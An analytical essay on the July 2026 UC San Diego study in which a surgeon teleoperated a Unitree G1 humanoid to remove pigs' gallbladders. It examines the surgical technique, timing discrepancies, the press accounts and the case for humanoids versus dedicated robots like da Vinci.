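# General-purpose humanoids versus dedicated surgical robots after the July 2026 pig surgeries

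## How gallbladder surgery and surgical robots work

A surgical robot holds and moves instruments inside a patient's body while a surgeon directs it from a console, a station with a camera image and a pair of hand controllers. This kind of remote control is called teleoperation. The best-known surgical robot, da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, is a dedicated machine, meaning that it only does surgery. A humanoid has a head, two arms and usually legs, and is intended for many tasks in places designed for people. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) at the University of California San Diego reported that a surgeon had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs by teleoperating a humanoid. Whether such a machine could compete with da Vinci depends a good deal on what the operation requires of the instruments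 and of whatever holds them.

Gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, is a sensible test. Michael Yip, a senior author of the San Diego paper, told Oitzman (2026), in *Beyond da Vinci*, that everybody in general surgery trains on it, and that it is common but hard enough to need dexterous tools. Estimates of how common it is differ. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, gives about 300,000 operations a year in the United States, while Peregrin (2025), in *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury*, gives 750,000 to 1 million for the keyhole version alone. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) also uses a figure above 750,000.

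### The operation, step by step

The gallbladder is a pouch up to 10 cm long on the underside of the liver. It stores bile, the digestive fluid that the liver makes. A short tube, the cystic duct, joins it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. A patient can do without the gallbladder and the cystic duct, but the common bile duct has to stay, so surgeons take the most care to avoid cutting it.

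Surgeons nearly always operate by laparoscopy, or keyhole surgery, passing a camera and long instruments through small cuts. The patient lies on their back under general anaesthetic, with the surgeon on the left side and an assistant on the right. The team makes an opening near the navel and pumps in carbon dioxide to a pressure of 15 mm of mercury, which lifts the abdominal wall off the organs to make room to work. The camera and instruments enter through ports, also called trocars, which are tubes that sit in the cuts. *How do I do it* (Majumder, Altieri and Brunt, 2020) describes a usual set of four: a 10 mm port at the navel for the camera and three 5 mm ports higher up, one below the breastbone and two under the right ribs. Tilting the table head-up and to the left lets the neighbouring organs fall away from the gallbladder.

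The next step is retraction, which means pulling tissue aside to see behind it. A grasper inserted through the outermost port holds the top of the gallbladder and pushes it up over the liver, towards the right shoulder. A second grasper pulls the neck of the gallbladder outwards and down. Together they open up the hepatocystic triangle, a small area bounded by the cystic duct, the edge of the liver and the common hepatic duct, which carries bile from the liver. The assistant mostly keeps constant tension on the first grasper and adjusts it when the surgeon needs a different view.

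The surgeon then opens the thin membrane along both sides of the gallbladder and clears fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle by teasing it apart and sparingly using an electrically heated tip. This step is dangerous because the surgeon can mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct and divide it, which is how most bile duct injuries happen, according to Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) in *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety*. One older method makes this mistake more likely because it identifies the cystic duct by where the neck of the gallbladder seems to narrow into a tube. *Twenty years after Erich Muhe* describes an optical illusion in which the cystic duct stays hidden and the common duct looks like it. The review *Biliary Complications Postlaparoscopic Cholecystectomy* cites a report that traced 97% of injuries primarily to such illusions and only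 3% to faulty technical skill. If that is right, a robot that moves more steadily does little to address the main cause of injury, though one that gives the surgeon a better view might.

The standard safeguard is the "critical view of safety", which the surgeon Steven Strasberg and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. Nobody clips or cuts anything until three conditions hold:

- The hepatocystic triangle is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
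- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver, so that the surface behind it shows.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

Once the surrounding tissue is gone, only the cystic duct and the cystic artery should remain. The surgeon identifies them by what they connect to rather than by how they look. A third structure, or one that continues behind the gallbladder towards the liver, is a reason to stop. Strasberg took the idea from open surgery, where surgeons freed the whole gallbladder until it hung by its duct and artery alone (*A perspective on the critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*). Because clipping is awkward in keyhole surgery when the gallbladder hangs that loosely, Strasberg asked surgeons to free only the lower third.

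SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries* also advises surgeons to pause before clipping and to finish the operation another way if they cannot get the critical view of safety. Kumar and colleagues could not get this view in six of 41 patients because of dense scarring, so they removed only part of the gallbladder in those six. None of the 41 had a bile duct injury. SAGES puts the overall injury rate at about 3 per 1,000 operations, and StatPearls puts it at about 6. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a SAGES white paper (Porter, Jorge and colleagues, 2025), recommends that robotic surgeons obtain the same view and not treat the technology as a substitute for it.

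After confirming the view, the surgeon closes the artery with small metal clips, two on the side that stays in the body and one on the gallbladder side, and cuts between them. The surgeon clips and cuts the duct in the same way. Some surgeons first inject dye into the duct and take an X-ray to check the anatomy.

The surgeon then peels the gallbladder off the liver, usually with a hooked electrode, working from the neck to the top. The instrument has to stay in a thin layer between the two organs, because cutting too deep makes the liver bleed or leak bile, and cutting too shallow opens the gallbladder and spills bile and stones. Majumder and colleagues leave the last strand uncut while they look for bleeding, so that they can lift the liver by the attached gallbladder. The gallbladder then goes into a bag and out through the largest port. StatPearls also recommends lowering the gas pressure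 to 8 mm of mercury for about two minutes, since full pressure can squeeze a bleeding vein shut and hide it.

### Why instruments pivot at the port

The instrument's shaft must pivot at the port, because moving it sideways there drags the body wall along and can tear it. Engineers call this fixed point the remote centre of motion. The surgeon can still tilt the shaft up and down or left and right, turn it about its own axis, and slide it in and out. *Ergonomics in laparoscopic surgery* lists these four movements for ordinary instruments. The tip sweeps out roughly a cone with its point at the port. Liang and colleagues cite design studies in which a cone 60 to 90 degrees wide, with targets 10 to 20 cm from the port, is enough for most keyhole work.

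The shaft behaves like a seesaw. When the hand goes left, the tip goes right. The size of the movement depends on how far in the instrument is, a point that surgeons who operate on horses know well and that *A Review of Equine Laparoscopy* explains clearly. Let *a* be the length of shaft outside the port and *b* the length inside. For a small sideways movement of the hand, *d*, the tip moves by

−(*b* / *a*) × *d*

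where the minus sign stands for the reversal. With 10 cm outside and 20 cm inside, a hand movement of 1 cm sends the tip 2 cm the other way. Draw the instrument back until the lengths swap, and the same hand movement shifts the tip by only half a centimetre. The rule applies to mistakes too: in the first position, a robot hand that is 1 mm out of place puts the tip 2 mm out.

Straight instruments also lack the wrist movement a surgeon has in open surgery. There, a hand can bring a blade or needle to a spot from almost any direction, which takes six independent movements, or degrees of freedom. *A Fully 3D-Printed Steerable Instrument for Minimally Invasive Surgery* reports four for a straight instrument in a port. The tip can still reach the spot, but only at the angle set by the port's position. A wristed instrument has a joint near its tip that bends in two directions, which restores the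 two missing movements. This helps when a surgeon has to work around the back of a duct or follow the curved bed of the gallbladder.

Such a wrist can be powered by the user's hand or by motors. ArtiSential, a hand-held instrument from LivsMed, is powered by hand. *Early experience with the ARTISENTIAL® articulated instruments in laparoscopic low anterior resection* describes how pulleys and cables carry the hand's movement down an 8 mm shaft to a two-jointed tip. Liang and colleagues found that the tip bends through twice the angle of the handle. Although the tip may bend the way the hand bends, the shaft still pivots in the port, so any person or robot holding the handle still has to allow for the seesaw effect. The early-experience article overstates the benefit when it says the instrument basically eliminates this effect.

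### Da Vinci

In the da Vinci system, the surgeon sits a short distance from the patient and looks into a closed viewer that shows the inside of the abdomen in three dimensions. The hand controllers send signals to a computer, which drives motors in a set of arms beside the operating table. The arms hold the camera and the instruments. Motorized wrists give each instrument seven degrees of freedom, the six of a free hand plus the opening and closing of the jaws. Foot pedals switch control from one arm to another, and the surgeon usually steers the camera as well. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* (Agarwal, Ang and Wong, 2026) explains that when the controllers reach the end of their travel, the surgeon presses a clutch and moves both hands back to a comfortable position while the instruments stay where they are.

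A computer between the hand and the tool can reverse the seesaw effect, so that the tip goes left when the hand goes left. It can also scale movement down, so that at a setting of three to one, a hand movement of 3 cm becomes 1 cm at the tip. And it can filter out tremor, the small, rapid shaking that every hand has. But earlier da Vinci generations give the surgeon no sense of touch, so the surgeon has to judge how hard an instrument is pulling by how the tissue looks. A closed viewer also keeps the surgeon from seeing gestures and glances around the table.

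Da Vinci also requires people at the bedside. *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy in children is associated with faster gastrointestinal recovery* describes a typical arrangement with the Xi model. Surgeons placed three 8 mm ports for the robot and a 12 mm port for an assistant, as far apart as a child's abdomen allowed so that the arms would not collide. They then docked the robot, bringing the cart that carries the arms up to the patient and connecting the arms to the ports. The team followed the surgical steps described above, using the assistant's port for suction, for clips when the surgeon needed them, and to remove the gallbladder.

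Research papers that compare something with da Vinci do not all use the same machine. Hospitals operate with commercial models such as the Xi and the newer da Vinci 5. The da Vinci Research Kit is a laboratory robot that engineers build from older da Vinci hardware to write and test their own control software. A humanoid that performs as well as the kit may therefore still perform worse than the robots hospitals use. Liang and colleagues used the kit for one set of bench exercises and an Xi for another, and they describe the kit as "research-oriented" and the Xi as the more mature product.

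### Mechanical and software pivots

A surgeon doing keyhole surgery by hand keeps the pivot in place by feel and practice. The da Vinci arm keeps it in place mechanically. During setup, the team aligns the arm's fixed point with the port, and the arm's construction then makes the instrument swing about that point wherever the motors send it.

A humanoid's arm has no such point built in. It can push an instrument's handle in directions that would lever the port through the body wall, so software has to rule those movements out. In the San Diego system, a camera in the robot's head first locates the ports using printed square markers. The surgeon's hand movement then sets the desired position and angle of the instrument's tip. The program uses a geometric model of the instrument, with its shaft running through the port, to search for the handle position that brings the tip closest to the target,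 with a penalty for bending the handle beyond its 45-degree limit. The arm moves its wrist there, and the calculation repeats.

This approach doesn't require special arms, and the pivot can be anywhere within the robot's reach. Engineers had already used it with general-purpose robot arms, though with instruments made for robots. However, the instrument turns about the program's estimate of the port's position. If that estimate is off by 5 mm, the arm will pivot around a point 5 mm from the port, and the instrument will push against the patient's body wall as it turns. Breathing also moves the port, so an estimate that was right at the start can become wrong.

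### The G1, a general-purpose humanoid

A humanoid is general-purpose because its body isn't designed for a single job. Da Vinci's arms are built to hold da Vinci's instruments, while a humanoid could in principle hold a surgeon's ordinary tools, fetch supplies and clean the room afterwards, with changes to its software and perhaps its hands. Yip told Oitzman that such a robot is "a potentially good platform for many things, but an expert at nothing."

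The San Diego team used the G1, a small commercial humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Unitree lists its standing height as 132 cm, which is roughly the height of a child of eight or nine. The robot is 45 cm wide and 20 cm deep when standing, and weighs about 35 kg including the battery, according to the same specification.

The basic version has 23 motorised joints, including five in each arm. An arm needs at least six to place its hand at any position and angle. The EDU version, which lets buyers write their own control software, can have up to 43 joints, including two extra at each wrist. Each arm can carry about 2 kg on the basic model and 3 kg on the EDU, depending on how far it stretches. The battery lasts about two hours. Unitree also tells users to keep a safe distance between the robot and people, which is hard to do at an operating table.

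Unitree lists the G1's "arm span" as about 45 cm, but this is probably the length of one arm, since the robot is already 45 cm wide when it stands. Liang and colleagues compare the figure with an adult's span of 1.6 to 1.8 m, which is measured from fingertip to fingertip. The G1's reach is short either way, but the gap is likely smaller than that comparison suggests.

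## What happened in the two pig operations

In April 2025 Elon Musk predicted on X that robots would surpass good human surgeons within a few years and the best within five. Lucas Zekai Liang, a doctoral student and first author of the San Diego paper, recalled in *人形机器人做手术上《Nature》，临床成熟度拿了2.5分* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the post prompted the group to take its existing work on humanoids in medicine into the operating room. By October the group had published *LapSurgie* (2025), which describes a first version of the system, made up of a console, a humanoid and off-the-shelf keyhole instruments, and reports a user study. Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, told Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, that the project went from conception to live surgery in nine months.

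The group used the G1 because it was one of the easier commercial humanoids to get at the time, Liang wrote in an email quoted by 胡 (2026) in *宇树机器人首次操刀活体手术，论文作者独家回应*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Liang added that the research was about the human-like shape, not this particular robot.

### At the console and at the table

Both operations took place in the university's surgical simulation center, which has fully equipped operating rooms. A veterinarian kept the pigs under general anaesthetic, and the center's staff cleaned and draped them. Both were female domestic pigs, but one was about 11 weeks old and the other about 16, according to *宇树机器人做了台手术，登上Nature*, an article in the Shanghai Securities News.

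The surgeon sat at a mobile console with two hand controllers of the type supplied with the da Vinci Research Kit. A foot pedal worked as a clutch. A headset replaced da Vinci's fixed viewer and showed the surgeon a three-dimensional picture from a two-lens camera in the pig's abdomen. A computer scaled the surgeon's hand movements and sent the commands to the robot over a network.

At the table, the G1 held the hand-powered ArtiSential instruments. The engineers made a mount that fixed the handle to the robot's hand and left its wrist free to bend. A small motor pushed the finger rings to open and close the jaws. The robot also wore a safety harness, which Liang and colleagues describe as a precaution the system can work without. Because of the harness, the operations can't show whether a G1 would stand safely on its own beside a patient for an hour.

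People did much of the work. Surgeons and clinical fellows made the openings and placed four ports, three of 5 mm and one of 12 mm, in the usual arrangement for a robotic gallbladder operation. Surgeons and engineers then moved the robot to the table and kept adjusting its position until its arms could move the instruments far enough in every direction. One senior surgeon worked the console in both operations. A bedside assistant, either another senior surgeon or a fellow experienced in keyhole surgery, steered the camera, pulled tissue aside, cleaned the lens and adjusted the instruments. In the first operation, a second humanoid briefly took over steering the camera and pulling tissue aside.

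Keeping the instruments pivoting at the ports was a constant problem. The robot's base drifted slightly and the pigs breathed, so the software's estimate of each port's position kept going out of date. The team used a filter to smooth the estimates over time, so that a sudden change wouldn't jerk the instrument. Such a filter can't correct a large drift, so when one occurred the team stopped and recalibrated. They also stopped when the picture got worse, an instrument did something unexpected, or the surgeon wanted to. During a stop the robot held the instruments still, and the team checked that everything worked before going on.

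### The two operations

Each operation followed the steps of an ordinary robotic gallbladder removal. The surgeon used the humanoid to clear the tissue around the cystic duct and artery and reach the critical view of safety. No clip applier that fitted the robot was available, so the team moved one of its arms out of the way and a person closed the duct and artery by hand. The surgeon then used the humanoid to peel the gallbladder off the liver.

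Liang and colleagues timed the steps in minutes and seconds and counted the interruptions. Their "active console time" is the time the surgeon spent directly moving instruments with the humanoid. A redeployment is a stop to recalibrate the robot or move it relative to the ports.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active console time | 56:15 | 31:59 |
| Start of robot work to start of dissection | 4:31 | 2:12 |
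| Start of dissection to critical view of safety | 15:42 | 6:19 |
| Critical view of safety to end of clipping | 4:04 | 3:19 |
| Peeling the gallbladder off the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 |
| Redeployments | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than 1 minute | 7 | 4 |

Neither operation needed conversion, which means giving up on the robot and finishing by ordinary keyhole or open surgery. The team had set the grounds for conversion beforehand: unstable circulation in the animal, too poor a view or too little room to continue safely, or a technical limit of the robot that made it unsafe to finish. They did not count the hand clipping as a conversion. That seems fair, since the robot went back to work afterwards, but the humanoid did not do every step of either operation.

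The first pig had no major complications. In the second, some bile spilled and the liver bled where the gallbladder had been attached. Liang and colleagues call both problems minor, and the team treated them with suction and an electrically heated instrument. Both are also known risks when surgeons detach a gallbladder by hand.

Liang later suggested to DoNews that the G1's short reach may have contributed. When one of its arms is fully extended, it can't follow the surgeon's hand any further. The surgeon has trouble noticing this at the console, where the picture shows only the inside of the abdomen, and Liang said unexpected movements can result. Yip also told Oitzman that reach was probably the main limitation, because operating with hand instruments means leaning over the patient and sometimes into the assistant's space.

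The explanation is plausible, but it is one author's view after the event. Confirming it would require a record of the arm's joint positions when the bleeding began. Liang thinks software could warn the surgeon when an arm is near its limit, or plan the robot's movements differently, but could not fully make up for a small body. Liang also thinks most of the control method should carry over to an adult-sized humanoid, which might solve many of the problems with reach.

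### Problems with the times

In case 1, the four timed steps add up to the reported total of 56:15. In case 2, they add up to 34:58, which is 2 minutes 59 seconds more than the reported 31:59. Leaving out the clipping brings case 2 to 31:39, 20 seconds below the reported total, but case 1 matches its total only with the clipping included. One of the case 2 figures is probably an error. The discrepancy has little effect on the comparison, since the second operation was 43% shorter by the reported totals and 38% shorter by the sum of the steps.

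If active console time is the time the surgeon spends moving instruments with the humanoid, the total should not include the minutes in which a person clipped by hand. Without them, the times are 52:11 and 31:39. Liang and colleagues also list clipping among the steps whose speed, they argue, is a sign of the system's precise control, but clipping by hand is not evidence of that.

Liang and colleagues write that redeploying the robot typically took at least three minutes and counted as a major pause, but case 1 had eight redeployments and only two major pauses. The first positioning of the robot may be one of the eight, and the team may have done several redeployments during a single pause. Some may also have lasted between one and three minutes, a range that neither kind of pause covers. If every redeployment took three minutes, the robot was out of action for 24 minutes in case 1 and 12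 in case 2. If only the major pauses count, the minimum is a little over 6 minutes in case 1 and 9 in case 2. The second operation therefore had fewer long interruptions than the first if one counts redeployments, but more if one counts major pauses.

Liang and colleagues do not report how long either operation took from start to finish. According to UC San Diego's press release, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the operations took "much longer" than they do with existing surgical robots because the team had to recalibrate the humanoids several times. Liu points out in the release that the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours and that one now takes 30 minutes. Case 2's time of 31:59 is not comparable with those 30 minutes because it leaves out placing the ports, bringing the robot to the table and every pause.

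Long pauses delay the schedule and also keep patients under anaesthetic for longer. Liang and colleagues call the active console time, when the surgeon was operating, "efficient", and that may be right. They also acknowledge that the long pauses disrupt the operation and that the technology has to reduce them before anyone uses it on people.

### What the surgeons thought of it

After the operations, four of the surgeons and trainees involved rated the system in a questionnaire, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Each answered only for the job they had done. One had set up the robot, two had assisted at the bedside and one had worked the console. All four also rated its overall readiness for clinical use, and the paper reports a mean of 2.5, which DoNews incorrectly calls a median.

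Setup got the highest rating for effectiveness, a 4. The console surgeon rated the console 4 for intuitiveness and 3 for effectiveness. The same surgeon, the only person in a position to rate how faithfully the instruments reproduced the surgeon's movements, gave that a 3, the middle of the scale. This rating is at odds with the paper's discussion section, where Liang and colleagues write that the instruments reached a level of fidelity "seldom observed in early-stage robotic systems". The two assistants gave an average of 3 for how well they could work beside the robot and 2.5 for whether that part was ready for the clinic.

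The surgeons' written comments are more useful than the average ratings, which are based on only one or two answers. They found dissection smooth as long as the robot stayed within its limits, but those limits were tight even for an operation in such a small area. The arms couldn't reach far enough or push hard enough, so the team often had to reposition the robot, and the console surgeon had to be especially watchful. Occasional overheating also interrupted the work, and it would be a bigger concern in operations longer than a gallbladder removal, which is fairly short. The surgeons liked how little room the robot took up and how well the system matched the instruments to the ports. One of them thought it worked better the second time.

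Like Cockerill, Liu described both problems and benefits. He said that operating with the humanoid felt like the early days of modern robotic surgery, with colliding instruments, a signal delay and "a need for constant repositioning". Liu and Ryan Broderick, another surgeon on the team, also said that the humanoid made them more precise and less tired, as existing surgical robots do. The pig operations offer little support for the claim about tiredness because, according to the paper, the robot's short reach, weak arms and frequent recalibration add to the surgeon's mental load.

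The people giving these opinions had a stake in the project. UC San Diego's account identifies two surgeons as the robot's operator, and both are authors of the paper, so the console ratings very likely come from an author. Three authors also declare outside interests. Broderick is a consultant to Stryker, Johnson & Johnson MedTech and Distalmotion, all of which sell surgical equipment. Yip co-founded Channel Robotics, sits on its board and owns a consulting business. Liu leads the university's part of a clinical trial called Alume. None of the authors declares a tie to Unitree or Intuitive. Distalmotion and Johnson & Johnson both develop dedicated surgical robots, so consulting for them gives Broderick no obvious reason to favour humanoids. People trying to oversell their robot would probably have given it a readiness score higher than 2.5.

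### Where the press accounts differ from the paper

In its press release, UC San Diego gave a different version of the second operation. It said that one humanoid and a human assistant performed the first operation, and two humanoids working side by side performed the second. The same version appears in the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026), ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) and Oitzman.

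Liang and colleagues contradict that account in their paper, reporting that the second humanoid helped only in case 1, for "a brief interval", and that people provided most of the bedside assistance in both cases. 上海证券报 explicitly reports that the two robots did not work together in case 2, and Cockerill also reports that the second robot was there only briefly. The published photograph of two humanoids at the table fits either account, since both robots did work there for a while.

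The second operation, which was the faster one, depended on a skilled human assistant at the bedside. An operation by two humanoids would suggest that the assistant could soon leave the bedside. The short period with two robots shows that a humanoid can hold a camera and pull tissue aside in a live animal, but not that it can do so for a whole operation.

The accounts also differ on who controlled the humanoid. Shi (2026), in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, writes that two surgeons did, and mentions only one pig. UC San Diego names one surgeon as the operator in its text but identifies a different one at the console in a photo caption. According to the paper, a single senior surgeon did all the console work in both operations. If two surgeons had shared that work, the comparison between the operations would be even weaker.

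The press release quotes Liu as saying that an operation with a humanoid is "just as precise" as one with a dedicated surgical robot. But Yip told Oitzman that the humanoid "will not be as accurate" as da Vinci, though it was accurate enough to finish the operation. The paper supports Yip, reporting gaps between the humanoid and established surgical robots in bench tests. Nobody measured the accuracy of the instruments inside the pigs.

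A smaller discrepancy concerns the robot's size. UC San Diego gives its height as 5 feet and its weight as 60 pounds, or about 152 cm and 27 kg. Unitree lists 132 cm and about 35 kg. The 20 cm difference in height matters because many of the problems in the operations came from the robot being too small.

### What two animals can show

"As a proof of concept, it absolutely worked," Broderick told ABC News. That is a reasonable description, since one success would have been enough to prove the concept and the team had two. The operations showed that a cheap general-purpose humanoid can be steady, strong and fast enough to dissect around a living animal's bile duct, even as the animal breathes, its tissue bleeds and the ports move.

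How often it would work is another matter. Suppose that each operation has the same chance *p* of being completed with the robot, and that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance of two successes in a row is then

*p* × *p*

A method that works half the time would succeed in both operations in a quarter of such studies, and one that works 22% of the time would do so in about one study in twenty. The two successes therefore rule out little more than a robot that nearly always fails.

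Two operations provide even less evidence about how often rare injuries occur. SAGES puts the rate of bile duct injury in ordinary practice at about 3 per 1,000 operations. Even if the rate with the humanoid were ten times as high, at 3 per 100, there would be a 94% chance of seeing no such injury in two operations. Liang and colleagues report only complications that occurred during surgery, so a slow bile leak that caused trouble days later would not be included.

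The study had no comparison group of similar pigs whose gallbladders were removed with da Vinci or by hand and timed in the same way. It is therefore impossible to tell from the two cases whether the bleeding in case 2 was typical of that surgeon, that pig or that robot. The team did compare the humanoid with other methods in training exercises, but these used plastic rings and pegs, so they could not measure bleeding. The pigs were also young and unlikely to have the dense gallbladder scarring that Kumar and colleagues found in some of their patients.

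The second operation was faster in every step, and the time from the start of dissection to the critical view of safety fell by 60%. The surgeon may well have got better at using the humanoid, since people usually improve after a first attempt. But there are several other possible reasons for the difference, and two operations are not enough to separate them.

One possible explanation for the difference in operating time is the pigs themselves, which differed in age by about five weeks. A little more fat around the duct in one of them could easily add several minutes. The bedside assistant may also have changed, and a good assistant makes dissection quicker. The robot was redeployed half as many times in the second operation, possibly because it was standing in a better place. In that case, the people positioning it had learned something, rather than the surgeon at the console.

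Clipping also took 18% less time in case 2, even though people did it by hand in both operations. Part of that difference may come from the time needed to move the robot's arm aside, but it suggests that some of the overall gain was unrelated to the surgeon's skill in controlling the humanoid.

The faster operation was also the one with bleeding and spilled bile. Separating the gallbladder from the liver took almost nine minutes less than in the earlier operation, and the liver bled in exactly that area. This may have been a coincidence, or the surgeon may have been working a little too fast for the robot. A shorter time is only an improvement if the result is at least as good, and surgeons who study learning curves normally look at complications as well as operating time.

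Liu is more optimistic. Liu told Cockerill that the first surgical robots took decades to get as far as live pigs, and that since this project took nine months, the technique should now improve "exponentially faster". But the team started with more than the early developers had. It bought a finished robot and finished wristed instruments, used hand controllers from da Vinci hardware, and could draw on years of published work on using software to keep an instrument pivoting at a port. The nine months show how quickly a group can now put such parts together, but two operations are too few to show how long it will take to make the result reliable.

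To establish a learning curve, the team would need to have several surgeons perform a longer series of operations on animals of similar size, and record the total time and all complications for each operation. Randomly assigning some of the pigs to da Vinci or ordinary keyhole surgery would also show whether the humanoid was catching up. In the email quoted by 胡, Liang listed large-scale validation, better precision, sterilisation, safety and regulatory approval among the things still missing, and expected it to be quite a long time before humanoids operate on patients.

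## Three views on where humanoids belong in surgery

Surgeons and engineers disagree about what a humanoid should do in an operating room. Some want it to operate, controlled by a surgeon at a console for now and perhaps by AI one day. Others would leave operating to dedicated robots such as da Vinci, since a machine designed for one job should do it better. A more modest proposal is for the humanoid to hold the camera, pull tissue aside and pass instruments while a person or a dedicated robot operates. Some people combine these views. The San Diego team, for example, expects humanoids to assist first and operate later.

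### Humanoids as operators

The most ambitious argument comes from *The robot will see you now* (Yip, 2025), an essay published in *Science Robotics* a year before the pig study. Yip mainly asks how robots could learn to do surgery by themselves. An AI system would need a huge number of examples to learn from. Collecting them with today's surgical robots takes too much labour and money, because the machines are expensive and only highly trained surgeons can use them. Recordings of operations also raise privacy problems.

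Makers of industrial humanoids have been getting around a similar shortage with foundation models, which are AI models that learn from large, varied datasets and can then perform many different tasks. Yip wants surgery to benefit from that work. Surgical robots with arms and many-fingered hands like those of industrial robots could use the same models and much of the same training data. According to *The Robot Will See You Now*, UC San Diego's summary of the essay, Yip also argues that a hospital can't justify buying a new special-purpose robot for every task.

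The pig operations did not test the argument about training data, because a surgeon controlled the instruments and a mount, rather than the robot's fingers, held them. The argument does not require a full humanoid, since two human-like arms on a wheeled cart could use the same data. It is also unclear how much learning to handle boxes teaches a robot about tissue that stretches, bleeds and tears.

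Shanglei Liu wants to bring surgery to people who live far from a large hospital, an argument that doesn't depend on AI. Liu told ABC News to imagine the robot "on a ship, in a village somewhere". According to UC San Diego, a dedicated system weighs about 1,800 pounds (820 kg), takes a large team to set up and usually needs a refitted room. Two people could lift a G1. Liang and colleagues add that the purchase price, the manufacturer's own disposable parts, maintenance contracts and training have largely confined robotic surgery to well-funded hospitals.

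The argument is convincing about transport, since a light robot is easier to get to a village, but less convincing about staff. The village would still need people to place the ports, position the robot, give the anaesthetic and assist at the table, as well as someone who could finish the operation by hand if the robot or the connection failed.

Zekai Liang, the paper's first author, bases his case on tools instead. The team could have built motorised instruments to suit the G1, and these would probably have been easier to control. Liang told DoNews that this would have meant returning to the thinking behind dedicated surgical robots. Hospitals already have instruments, rooms and routines designed around the human body, and the team wanted to find out whether a robot with that shape could use them. The team's engineers therefore changed little of the robot's hardware and put most of their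 effort into control software.

The G1 is "general-purpose" only in a limited sense, because each new instrument still needs its own control model, as DoNews points out, and each new task needs its own data and safety rules. Using hand instruments also made the robot less accurate, because the manufacturer doesn't publish their exact dimensions and the team had to measure them. Liang's choice made the experiment a fairer test of the human shape, but it may not be the best way to build a robot for patients.

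### The Linyan experiment

The Chinese company Linyan Medical has gone further and made the humanoid its product. Its founder, Liu Yang, described the plan to the healthcare news outlet 动脉网 in *人形机器人是噱头？国产已完成手术* (2026). In August 2026 a surgeon working with the company teleoperated a humanoid to perform a laminectomy on an animal. This operation removes the lamina, a plate of vertebral bone that covers the spinal cord. The surgeon grinds the bone away with a drill, and in a human patient a small error in depth or angle could cause paralysis or death.

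The surgeon operated with an augmented-reality view that added the positions of bones, nerves and blood vessels to the camera image. Liu Yang said the operation required accuracy within 1 mm. The animal reportedly had no nerve injury and no tear in the membrane around the spinal cord.

Only the company's account of this experiment is available, and it leaves out the species, the number of animals and how long the operation took. The 1 mm figure is a requirement, and Liu Yang gave no measurement showing that the robot met it. If the account is accurate, the experiment extends the San Diego result to bone, where the drill has to push against something hard. But bone is easier in one way because, unlike a gallbladder, it doesn't change shape when an instrument touches it.

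The augmented-reality picture may partly explain the success. China approved Linyan's navigation system in 2024, and the company says surgeons have used it in more than 2,000 operations. Those surgeons didn't need a humanoid to benefit from it, and a dedicated robot could presumably display the same picture.

Less than two weeks after the experiment, Linyan announced a project to build a humanoid surgical robot around a "surgical world model", an AI model meant to understand an operation and anticipate what comes next. For now the model helps plan the operation, produce the picture and check accuracy, while the surgeon makes every decision and controls every movement.

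Liu Yang thinks the humanoid may be the final form of the automated operating room. In Liu Yang's view, da Vinci can move instruments but can't decide how to use them. It also needs its own instruments and disposable parts and a suitable room, and a hospital that wants to automate another kind of surgery has to buy another system. The last point is a little unfair, because keyhole surgery covers many operations, but da Vinci would not be much use for a laminectomy.

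Liu Yang's best point is that a humanoid might both operate and do the supporting work in the room, most of which a dedicated arm can't do. Liu Yang estimated that passing instruments, positioning the patient, exposing the area and holding tissue aside take up 30 to 40% of an operation, but gave no source. Automating all of this work would not shorten an operation by that much, because some of it happens while the surgeon is operating.

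Linyan hopes to begin exploratory work in people in two to three years and to have humanoids in leading Chinese hospitals in three to five. That seems optimistic given the problems Liu Yang lists. The robot doesn't yet have fine enough control over how hard it presses on bone or pulls on tissue, and it has to keep track of its surroundings despite blood, smoke and the patient's breathing. Liu Yang also notes that da Vinci took 20 years to mature.

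### Dedicated robots as operators

Most people in the field probably still think dedicated robots should do the operating. Even 动脉网, in an article largely sympathetic to humanoids, describes near-agreement that robots don't need a human shape and that arms like da Vinci's are good enough for the operations they were built for.

Specialisation helps with accuracy. Intuitive designs both da Vinci's arms and its instruments, so its engineers know the exact dimensions of everything between the motors and the tip. Liang and colleagues say their humanoid was less accurate than an "integrated, purpose-built" robot partly because they measured dimensions by hand and estimated the pivot.

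In *Three Years to Redundancy?* (Future Medicine, 2026), published five months before the pig study, a doctor in surgical training replied to Musk and argued for dedicated robots. The doctor argued that progress in controlled industrial settings is a poor guide to progress in hospitals, where regulation, complicated routines and patient safety slow it down. If surgery without a human operator ever arrives, the doctor expects it to come through "purpose-built surgical systems" with tight limits on what they can do. Surgeons had already performed nearly 18 million robot-assisted operations, and companies could add automation to those robots gradually. With a humanoid, surgeons would have to learn to trust both the machine and its decisions.

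Some roboticists also doubt that humanoids will become as capable as their makers promise. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes several of them. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which builds humanoids itself, said it is easy to make a robot that looks like a person but much harder to make one that moves like a person. This matters in surgery because a surgeon at a console can supply the judgement that a robot lacks, but can't make its arms longer or its motors more precise.

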